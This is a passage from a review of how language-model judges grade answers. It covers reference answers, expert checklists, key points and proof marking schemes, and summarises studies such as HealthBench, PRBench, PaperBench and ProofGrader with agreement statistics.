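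The figure for wrong references is low partly because the prompt tells the judge that the reference is always correct. A judge that follows this instruction should reject nearly every correct answer when the reference is wrong. Judges sometimes disregard the reference, though, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that their scores become unreliable when it conflicts with what they would otherwise mark correct. An irrelevant reference did no measurable harm.

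People building a benchmark can therefore check model-written answers instead of writing their own. Krumdick and colleagues recommend this checking as a minimum. But the comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer. A judge most needs help on the other questions, and there the person checking has to notice the mistake and write a correct answer, which still takes an expert.

Without such checks, references can be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 faulty. Some had a wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated an area of zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that trusted this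 reference would have rejected every correct solution.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Judges tend to overrate their own answers, a bias known as *self-preference*. Krumdick and colleagues compared the mistakes judges made when grading their own answers and other models' answers. On average, judges accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, whichever reference they had. The gap was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. Giving judges the expert's answer reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and it narrowed the gap.

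Some of this apparent favouritism may arise because a model makes the same mistake as a candidate and as a judge. A model that wrongly treats the $3,000 payment as the expense in the lease question will probably give that figure when answering and accept it when judging. It would accept the same figure from another model too, but its own answer is more likely to contain it. Giving the judge an expert's answer corrects the mistake, whereas telling it to be impartial would not.

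Badshah and Sajjad earlier reported similar results on factual questions. They found that when the prompt included reference answers, models showed no significant tendency to favour their own outputs, and models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately. Krumdick and colleagues warn that reusing a model's answers as references can increase this bias, even if it also improves overall agreement. It therefore seems sensible to take references from a model that is neither the judge nor a candidate.

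### Why the ability to answer limits grading

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple mathematical explanation of why the benefit of an expert's answer depends on the judge's own ability. Suppose that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and accepts the candidate's if the two match. Let *c* be the probability that the judge's answer is right and *k* the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct candidate answer with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong answers.

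The researchers measure how well the judge separates right from wrong by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Under the assumptions above,

AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

This exceeds 0.5 only if *c* is greater than 1/*k*, so the judge must answer better than chance before its grades carry any information. The formula is best treated as an upper limit, because random variation in the scores and mistakes shared by the judge and the candidate both lower the AUC. Shared mistakes are likely when the two models have learned from similar data.

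Chen and colleagues compared this ceiling with the grades of two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku:

| Questions | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Ceiling on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free answers | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions, free answers | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
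| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Sonnet did barely better than guessing when it answered research mathematics questions, and its grades on them were no better than chance. Four judges from other developers showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V4-flash, for example, answered 73% of the science questions correctly and had an AUC of 0.76 on them. It answered only 8% of the mathematics questions correctly, mostly because it ran out of space before giving an answer, and its AUC on them was 0.31.

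Haiku's result on the science questions exceeds the ceiling. One likely reason is that a judge can raise its AUC without telling right answers from wrong ones, by giving lower scores on questions that look hard. For the mathematics and factual questions, the researchers removed this effect by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They could not do this for the science set, which had only one answer per question. Two of the smaller judges also exceed the ceiling on factual questions, probably for the same reason, since their figures lack the correction. The formula has therefore passed only a few tests that are free of this effect.

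Chen and colleagues also limit their claim to questions with one right answer and a judge that has neither a checklist nor outside evidence. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than solving the problem, for instance when the answer has the wrong units or one step of a proof plainly fails. The idea of matching the judge's own answer doesn't apply to open-ended writing.

### Too generous without a reference

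Many judges are too generous. They seem to accept a candidate answer because they find it plausible, without solving the problem, as GPT-4 did with the wrong maths solutions in the MT-Bench test. If judges worked as the formula assumes, ignorance would mostly make them too strict. The lease question has countless possible wrong figures, so a judge that got it right half the time would reject half of all correct answers and accept hardly any wrong ones.

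Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges in three languages tended to credit incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human labels on part of the data showed that these changes were generally correct. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't indicate the typical effect. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

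Scores on a scale show a similar tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied when the same judge rated the same response again. According to the study, this happens because most responses look strong in isolation. A reference gives the judge something to compare a response with, but so does a second response, which is one reason pairwise grading can reduce the problem.

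### A current judge on questions nobody can answer from memory

The finance study used old judges, and a current model could answer many more of its questions. A reference should help less on those questions but still help a lot where the judge cannot find the answer itself. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested such a case with Claude Opus 5.5 in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*.

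The study's 755 questions concern published research on perovskite solar cells. Some require a single value from one paper, while others require a median or a trend across many papers. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of individual devices. Six systems built on the model Qwen3-14B answered every question, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were correct. Three judges then graded the answers, both with the computed answer and a rule on how much error to allow, and without them.

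| Judge | Correct answer in the prompt | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

Even Opus 5.5, one of the strongest available models, graded far worse without the expert's answer. It rejected almost a third of the correct answers and accepted about one in nine of the wrong ones, while the two small judges accepted about half of the wrong ones. Giving Opus 5.5 passages from the research papers raised its kappa only slightly, to 0.576. A judge cannot check a median over hundreds of devices against eight passages. On questions about comparisons and trends, its kappa was at most 0.09 without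 the expert's answer and at least 0.90 with it.

Most of these mistakes cancelled out in the average score. Without the correct answers, Opus 5.5 reported an overall accuracy of 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, because it wrongly accepted about 400 answers and wrongly rejected about 280. Both small judges gave first place to the system that answered from memory, which was actually the worst of the six, with only 4.2% of its answers correct.

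Opus 5.5 also accepted far too many wrong answers from one system, which answered by querying the database of device records. When it was not given the correct answer, it accepted 46.6% of them, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched the papers. When it could also read the queries and their results, it detected errors such as an average in place of a median, but it still accepted 26.0%. When it was given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

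These references came from a program, not from experts, and they were numbers, which are easier to compare than a page of prose. Judges saw the rule on allowable error only when they were given the correct answer, so judges without it may have rejected some answers whose error was within the official limit. The study is still good evidence that newer models have not removed the need for references. The small judges made many mistakes even when they had the correct answer, so a reference doesn't fully make up for a weak judge.

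The little evidence on current judges and more open tasks is less encouraging. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, compared three prompts on 48 tasks, with DeepSeek V3.2 and two Claude Sonnet models as judges. A prompt with an expert's reference answer matched human verdicts as well as a plain prompt or slightly better. A prompt that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than the plain one. Small differences mean little with so few tasks, but a gain as large as the one on finance or solar cells would probably have been visible.

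## Expert checklists and key points

A reference answer shows the judge what one expert would write, but the judge still has to decide which parts of it matter. With a checklist, the expert makes that decision in advance for each question. Several large benchmarks of medical, legal, financial and research work now use checklists.

### Turning an expert's judgement into a score

Akyürek and colleagues gave the professionals who wrote PRBench rules for its grading criteria. Each criterion had to be correct, cover exactly one point, contain all the information needed to mark it, and be clear enough that most readers would mark it the same way. The criteria for a question could not overlap, so that an answer would not lose points twice for one mistake. Together they had to cover everything a perfect answer would contain. Before choosing a weight, the expert placed the criterion in one of six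 levels, from critically important to critically detrimental. A second expert then reviewed and edited the list.

The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program calculates the score. In the version that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use for long research reports, the score is

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ(positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The formula divides the answer's points by the total of the positive weights, which is the most an answer could earn.

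An accountant might write this checklist for the lease question, with the last two columns showing the judge's verdicts on one answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an expense of $7,875 for 2023 | +5 | yes | 5 |
| Accrues the unpaid $4,875 | +3 | no | 0 |
| Treats the telephones as low-value assets | +2 | yes | 2 |
| States that IFRS 16 requires this treatment | −4 | yes | −4 |

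The fourth criterion has a negative weight because the standard only permits the treatment, so an answer that meets the criterion contains a mistake. The answer earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. The positive weights add up to 10, so it scores 3/10.

Without the false statement about IFRS 16, the same answer would have scored 7/10. If the accountant had considered the mistake minor and weighted it −1, the score would have been 6/10. An answer that met only the second criterion would also score 3/10, without giving the expense the question asks about. The four verdicts are therefore more informative than the total, which depends heavily on weights that another expert might have set differently.

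An answer that met only the fourth criterion would score −4/10, but Akyürek and colleagues limit their scores to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues give every ProfBench criterion a positive weight, from 1 for an additional point to 4 for a critical one.

Sharma and colleagues also tried partial credit, with mᵢ set to 0.5 for a criterion that an answer partly satisfies. Agreement between judges and people fell from a macro-F1 of about 0.72–0.76 with two verdicts to 0.53–0.57 with three. Some of that fall is expected because agreeing on one of three verdicts is harder than agreeing on one of two. But partial credit didn't change the ranking of the three systems they tested, so it seems to have added little.

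Very large tasks need more structure than a flat list. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine-learning papers from scratch, and it organizes each checklist as a tree. The top level is the whole replication, the branches below it are the paper's main contributions, and the lowest level contains single requirements that the judge passes or fails. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, a requirement with a quarter of the weight in a branch that has half the total weight is worth an eighth of the final score.

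### One verdict per criterion or one overall score

The judge could also read the whole checklist and give a single mark. On the lease answer above, it might give 7 out of 10 because the main figure is right, or 3 because it added up the points. The expert's weights would then be only advice, and nobody could check how the judge had used them. But the judge could consider something the expert forgot to list.

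Separate verdicts are easier to check, and they reduce the *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression of a piece of work influences the marks for each part. Many developers therefore send the judge a separate request for each criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research on essay scoring and instruction following in which separate requests tended to bring a judge's marks closer to those of human graders.

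A middle option is for the judge to read the whole checklist at once but return a verdict on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran the same judges both ways. Reading the whole list together cost about half to four fifths as much as judging each criterion separately, and the study's main conclusions were the same.

Even a general scoring guide, one not written for a specific question, seems to improve on unstructured grading. In *iRULER* (2026), a judge that scored essays with such a guide agreed with two university writing tutors at a weighted kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a text-based judge. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only two tutors.

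### Key points taken from an expert's text

Key points need less new writing than a checklist because they come from the expert's existing answer. Someone splits that answer into separate facts, and the judge counts how many the candidate answer contains. If the required facts in the lease answer are the low-value treatment, the $7,875 expense and the $4,875 accrual, an answer with the first two covers 2/3 of them. The total of $21,000 over two years could be an optional fact, which a good answer may leave out.

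This idea is older than judge models. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the *Pyramid method* for grading summaries in 2004. Several people summarise the same text, and each fact gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that include it. The weights reflect what the writers as a group thought important, so no single summary has to serve as the standard. Around the same time, assessors at TREC, a long-running series of US government tests of search systems, began to divide the facts in an answer into "vital" and "okay" facts. Only a missing vital fact lowered an answer's coverage, while including an okay fact just let the answer be longer before it lost points for length.

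*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to research writing. An AI system receives the abstract of a recent paper and has to find the relevant earlier work and write the paper's "related work" section. A language model extracts key points from the section that the paper's own authors wrote, and a judge calculates the share that the system's version covers. The main test used 63 papers. OpenAI's DeepResearch, one of the stronger systems, covered 39.2% of the key points. Patel and colleagues compared their automatic measures with human judgments and describe the agreement as strong.

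It's hard to say how bad 39.2% is without knowing what share of the points a second expert would cover. That share could be well below 100%, because two researchers who wrote a related-work section for the same paper would choose different work to discuss, and neither would cover all of the other's points.

Patel and colleagues deal with this problem more directly when they grade a system's choice of sources. They divide the sources that the experts cited into important ones and ones that a writer could omit or replace, and they count only the important ones. They expect every good answer to include these, and treat the rest of the experts' list as one reasonable selection among many. Without this division, a list of key points makes every choice the experts made a requirement.

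Key points also lack negative weights. A section that covered every point and added three false claims would get full marks for coverage, so Patel and colleagues check separately whether the cited sources support the claims.

### How well judges apply the main checklists

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the largest of the well-known expert-written sets. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by physicians. The table compares it with four others. Each agreement figure is for either the best-performing judge or the researchers' main judge.

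| Set | Who wrote the criteria | Tasks | Criteria | Judge | Macro-F1 with people | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| PaperBench | researchers, with an author of each paper | 20 | 8,316 | o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ProfBench | 38 science and business professionals | 80 | about 2,450 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.58 |
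| PRBench | 182 law and finance professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ResearchRubrics | people with a strong science or technical background | 101 | 2,593 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.44–0.52 |

The last column uses the relation kappa = 2 × macro-F1 − 1, which holds exactly for yes-or-no verdicts if the judge and the experts mark the same share of criteria as met. It is only approximate if one of them is stricter, but it fits the published figures well. For PRBench it gives 0.604, and Akyürek and colleagues report 0.605.

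A macro-F1 of 0.8 can correspond to a kappa of 0.6, which means that the judge has removed only 60% of the disagreement expected by chance. Some criteria are harder to mark than others, so these figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks. A more useful comparison is between each judge's score and the agreement between experts on the same material.

On PRBench, the judge does about as well as a second expert, but the experts agree with each other only moderately. On ProfBench, two more specialists in the same field marked 1,127 of the verdicts again, and the three agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912. The best judge is far below that. ProfBench's reviewers had flagged 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which may explain why the specialists agreed so closely on the final versions. If so, clear criteria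 help people more than they help AI judges.

The ProfBench average also hides large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 was 0.87 in physics and 0.83 in consulting, but 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry. Wang and colleagues also measured whether a judge favours particular models. For each of three models' answers, they calculated the gap between the share of criteria the judge marked as met and the share the experts marked as met, then took the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. This difference was one percentage point when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but 13.8 points, enough to change a ranking, when the judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model.

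In ResearchRubrics, nine people graded 303 reports. The judges' agreement with them was at least 12 points below the best human agreement. "Expert" means less here than in the other sets, because the writers had a strong technical background and chose subjects they knew but were not specialists in each question's subject. Their knowledge is probably adequate for consumer questions and less so for technical ones.

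For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with those of AI judges. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84, while random verdicts would get 0.49. The judge receives the paper, the whole checklist, the requirement being graded and the ten most relevant files. Many of these requirements concern what a program does or produces, which is easier to establish than whether medical advice is appropriate, so the higher figure isn't surprising. The researchers consider the judge less accurate than an expert.

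### What the HealthBench figure covers

The HealthBench figure comes from 34 *consensus criteria*, which apply to many conversations. Physicians graded 29,511 answers on them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries Google shows above search results, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost identical to the published 0.709.

The result is therefore reproducible, but it covers only a small part of the judge's work. When the same study used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria had each been written by physicians for a single conversation. The check on the 34 consensus criteria doesn't show how well the judge grades these specific criteria. They could be easier to grade, since "recommends a blood test" leaves less room for opinion than "communicates clearly", but that would need a separate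 test.

Physicians disagree about HealthBench criteria too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians marked the same 911 items, and their verdicts agreed with a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512. Converting these verdicts into scores for 78 cases gave an average difference of 0.235 between the two physicians, almost a quarter of the distance from zero to full marks. On 52 of the original English cases, the judges' agreement with the physicians was 0.667–0.674, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. The judges are somewhat worse than a second physician, which is itself not a very high standard.

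HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, tests answers to questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a wider set of medical tests, describes it as having 525 cases, each with its own criteria written by physicians. The score now adjusts for length because longer answers can do better in automatic grading.

### Errors that judges share

If different judges made different mistakes, a developer could combine several of them by majority vote. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges' mistakes do differ. They collected 5,003 human verdicts from seven benchmarks, including HealthBench and a set of chemistry answers with question-specific checklists. Other benchmarks used scales, for example to rate the quality of learners' essays or chatbot replies. The judges were fast, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two *decision models*,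 Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation, so it might make different mistakes from the other judges.

For each of the seven sets with scales, the researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, they gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often.

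On HealthBench, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 24.8%. The tendency therefore also appears on a set without scales, though the share is well below the 86.5% for the seven sets with scales combined. On one of those seven, the learners' essays, the language models repeated the Decider's most confident errors no more often than expected.

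Some of these shared "errors" may not be errors, because the judges might have sided with a minority of the human raters. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors involved items the raters disagreed about. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous. No panel of judges did significantly better than its most accurate member in any of the tests.

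For the same reason, agreement between judges is poor evidence that they are right. On all seven sets with scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* reworded checklists to make them clearer, without using any human verdicts. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. A developer who revises a checklist until two judges agree may only be removing useful disagreements.

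Judges are often too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time on criteria the experts marked as not met, but less often on criteria the experts marked as met. The study suggests that judges and experts treat partly satisfied criteria differently. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for each of the 11 models compared than a judge trained to match physicians did.

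Judges can be too lenient or too strict. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 marked about 5 percentage points more criteria as met than the experts did, and GPT-4.1-nano marked 14.5 points fewer on one model's answers. The effect on the score also depends on whether a criterion's weight is positive or negative. A judge that marks too few criteria as met gives too few points for good content but also deducts too few for mistakes.

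### Checklists compared with reference answers

A direct comparison of reference answers and checklists would have the same judge use each to grade answers that experts have already graded. Ideally the checklist would come from the reference answer, so that both contained the same knowledge. Published tests of this kind on open-ended tasks are hard to find.

The agreement figures in this section cannot replace such a test. Krumdick and colleagues obtained much higher kappas with reference answers in pairwise grading, but the questions were settled and the pairs fairly easy. The checklist figures measure only whether judge and expert agree on single criteria. A judge could mark every criterion as an expert would and still prefer the wrong answer overall if the criteria or weights were badly chosen.

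On questions like the lease one, a short reference answer contains nearly everything a checklist would, so the judge probably loses little by using it. A checklist should have a larger advantage on questions like the dinner one, provided the expert doesn't turn a personal choice into a criterion. One ProfBench task is to write an investment memo about a fund that raises money for vaccines, and one criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A banker could write an excellent memo without saying so, but it would lose points, much as it would if graded against a reference answer.

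### Checklists written by models

A language model can write a checklist in seconds. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the scores that answers received with model-written and human-written checklists. The Spearman correlation was moderate, ranging from 0.331 to 0.545 depending on the method. The best results came from showing the model human-written checklists for similar questions. With the better methods, the overall average score was within 5% of the average with human checklists, but scores for individual questions often differed. Model-written checklists may therefore be good enough to estimate a model's overall performance, but they are less reliable for deciding which answers are good.

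The study treats the human checklist as correct, so a model-written one could at best equal it. To find out which is better, one would have to compare both with experts' own opinions of the answers.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to this when they had a language model expand and rephrase their human-written criteria. Agreement between Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and people's, measured by macro-F1, fell by about 20 points, for instance from 0.760 to 0.564 on one system's reports. They attribute this to changes in meaning and emphasis. Rewording may slightly change what a criterion requires, and a judge that applies the new version correctly will then disagree with a person who applied the original. The result is a strong reason not to rewrite criteria automatically, but the experiment didn't test checklists that a model writes from scratch.

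Grading may also favour the model that wrote the criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch-Bench, an earlier set of research tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference reports. The same model then scored more than 97% of the available marks on each of four aspects, by far the best result. They were presenting a competing benchmark, but their objection is sound, because a model that writes the criteria is likely to include the points it would itself make.

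Sharma and colleagues rejected the compromise of having people check a model's draft, because reviewers tend to accept what is already written. They had people write every criterion from scratch instead. No one has tested whether this improves the grades enough to justify the extra work.

### When finer criteria lower accuracy

Splitting a broad criterion into several narrow ones should make each decision easier for the judge. Random mistakes on many small decisions also tend to cancel out in the total, but a consistent tendency to be too strict doesn't. Each new criterion also risks requiring something that a good answer might lack.

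Some evidence suggests that the disadvantages can outweigh the advantages. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study of a real thermodynamics exam with 252 students, in which fine-grained marking criteria made AI grading less accurate. They suggest that models often look for the supplied wording without checking the physics. A student who takes a different but valid route would then lose marks at every step. *Agreement Without Alignment* also cites work in which more complex checklists lowered agreement with people.

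Some kinds of added detail can help, though. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, macro-F1 with two verdicts rose by 1 to 3 points. An example clarifies what would satisfy the criterion without adding another requirement. A judge could mistake the example for the only acceptable one, but in this test the benefit outweighed any such harm.

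More detailed guidance may not help models grade essays. Yeadon and colleagues had five recent models mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Adding marking guidance did not bring the models' ranking of the scripts closer to the human markers' ranking. The qualities of a good essay may be hard to express as criteria, or the human marks may be too inconsistent for any judge to match.

### What a checklist leaves out

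The formula ignores everything that isn't on the list. An answer to the lease question could include a useful warning about tax or a made-up rule about leased cars, and its score wouldn't change. Before publishing PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues asked an independent expert to agree or disagree with each criterion, and the expert agreed with 93.9% of them. This shows that the listed criteria are mostly valid, but not that the list is complete. To test completeness, an expert could grade some answers without the checklist, then note every reason for their marks that the criteria don't cover.

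Checklists also tend to reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In ResearchRubrics, length and score correlated at about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. Some of this is deserved, because a longer report may contain more useful information. Wang and colleagues tested the effect by changing a setting that controls how much GPT-5 writes. The effect was small for that model, with answers 31% shorter scoring 3.0 points lower and answers 32% longer scoring 1.1 points higher.

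Even when a checklist includes the qualities that make an essay worth reading, points for things that are easier to agree on can outweigh them in the total. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean language and literature score 6 student essays and 24 model essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. The model essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. All 72 ratings of the model essays gave full marks for spelling, and 70 gave full marks for register. But the student essays had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, which were among the criteria on which the readers agreed least. Because human readers gave these marks, the problem lies in the scoring method, not in a judge model.

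An answer's overall coherence is particularly hard to assess with a checklist. PRBench's rules require each criterion to cover one point, and such criteria cannot easily show whether an argument develops logically or whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, including clarity and format, so a report could meet nearly all the others even if its correct statements were poorly organized.

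A partial solution is to make the order count, as PLawBench does for the steps of legal reasoning. That works where there is one proper sequence, but it would penalise an equally well-organised essay that uses a different order. Patel and colleagues instead assess coherence separately from the key points. A judge compares the system's related-work section with the one in the original paper and chooses the better organised of the two. They vary the order in which the texts are presented to avoid bias. The system's section can win with a completely different structure because it isn't scored on how closely it matches the original.

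## Proofs, where other routes can be right

As with the lease question, experts can usually settle whether a mathematical proof in ordinary language holds, so they can identify a judge's mistakes. As with the dinner question, many different answers can be correct, but whether a proof is correct depends on logic, not taste.

The claim that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can be proved in more than one way. One proof uses induction. The claim is true for *n* = 1, and if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives (*n* + 1)². Another proof uses two rows, with the sum written forwards in the first and backwards in the second. Each of the *n* columns adds up to 2*n*, so twice the sum is 2*n*². Both proofs are complete, but they have no step in common, so a judge that looks for the steps of the induction will find none in the second proof.

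No simple program can check proofs written in ordinary language. Software such as Lean verifies proofs written in a formal language, but automatic translation into that language is still unreliable. Checking only the final answer misses too many invalid proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

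### How people grade with a reference solution

For the corpus, 13 people graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. All the graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. They saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. They marked the proof correct or incorrect and explained why. Written guidelines specified what a correct proof could leave out, and graders could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible flaws in each proof from the model o4-mini, which did not significantly change how often they agreed with that model.

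Two people graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* is about 5%. The true error rate could be higher, since two graders who overlook the same gap will agree. If 43% of these proofs were correct, as in the whole corpus, kappa is about 0.80, well above the kappa for PRBench's finance and law experts. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so they are little evidence of differences of opinion.

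### What a marking scheme adds

It is harder to decide how much credit an unfinished proof deserves. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using 145 problems from six competitions. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts marked each of the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

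The experts used a *marking scheme* for each problem, a checklist that divides the seven marks among the steps of a solution. It also lists arguments that earn nothing and mistakes that lose marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the official solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. The graders treated the scheme as a guide and gave credit for valid alternative solutions. When two graders scored the same proof, their scores differed by at most one mark 87.5% of the time.

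Six judges then marked the proofs with four sets of materials. The table shows their mean absolute error, in marks out of seven:

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
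| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, every judge was too generous, by between 0.9 and 2.6 marks on average. The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the reference solution did. A reference solution shows what a finished proof looks like, but not how many marks a partial proof is worth.

The next table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between judge and experts for proofs of the same problem. This measure is rough because each problem had only three proofs.

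| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.435 | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5 | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.536 | 0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.319 | 0.410 | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| o4-mini | 0.430 | 0.465 | 0.505 | 0.476 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.102 | 0.289 | 0.450 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.343 | 0.377 | 0.479 |

DeepSeek-R1's ranking improved greatly, while o3's improved only a little even though its error fell by over 40%. For o3, the materials mainly corrected how high or low its marks were overall.

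Five of the six judges had a lower error with the scheme alone than with both documents. This difference can't be attributed to the reference solution alone, because the wording of the prompt also changed. Judges given only the scheme were told to follow it exactly. Judges given both documents were told to treat the scheme as advisory, put mathematical validity first, and match unfamiliar steps to checkpoints with the same logical role. Ma and colleagues also tested a strict prompt with both documents, which gave errors of 1.10 for o3, 1.23 for Gemini and 1.27 for o4-mini, all slightly worse than with the scheme alone. The reference solution therefore seems to add nothing once a judge has a scheme and strict instructions.

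The flexible prompt was better for o3 and the strict one for Gemini and o4-mini. The strict prompt lowered the average mark of all three judges by 0.3 to 0.4, which helped Gemini and o4-mini, whose marks were too high, and hurt o3, whose average was already right. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' conclusion that a strong judge can handle alternative routes by itself, while a weaker one needs firmer instructions. The strict prompt also made all three judges worse at ranking the proofs.

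Since the experts and the judges used the same marking schemes, some of their agreement could come from dividing the marks the same way. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with newly generated schemes. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with schemes from Gemini and to 1.20 with schemes that o3 had written. Without any materials, its error was 1.68, so about 70% of the improvement doesn't depend on sharing the experts' scheme. The ranking with Gemini's schemes was as good as before (0.515), which suggests that the judge mostly lost the experts' way of dividing the marks. Some of the new schemes may also have been worse.

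The study's final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and the flexible prompt, and takes the median of five runs. Its error is 0.93. To test whether it could pick out good proofs, the researchers had it choose the best of 16 for each of 29 problems. The experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 marks, compared with 2.48 for those of a judge that only labelled proofs "correct" or "incorrect" and 4.62 for choosing the best proof every time.

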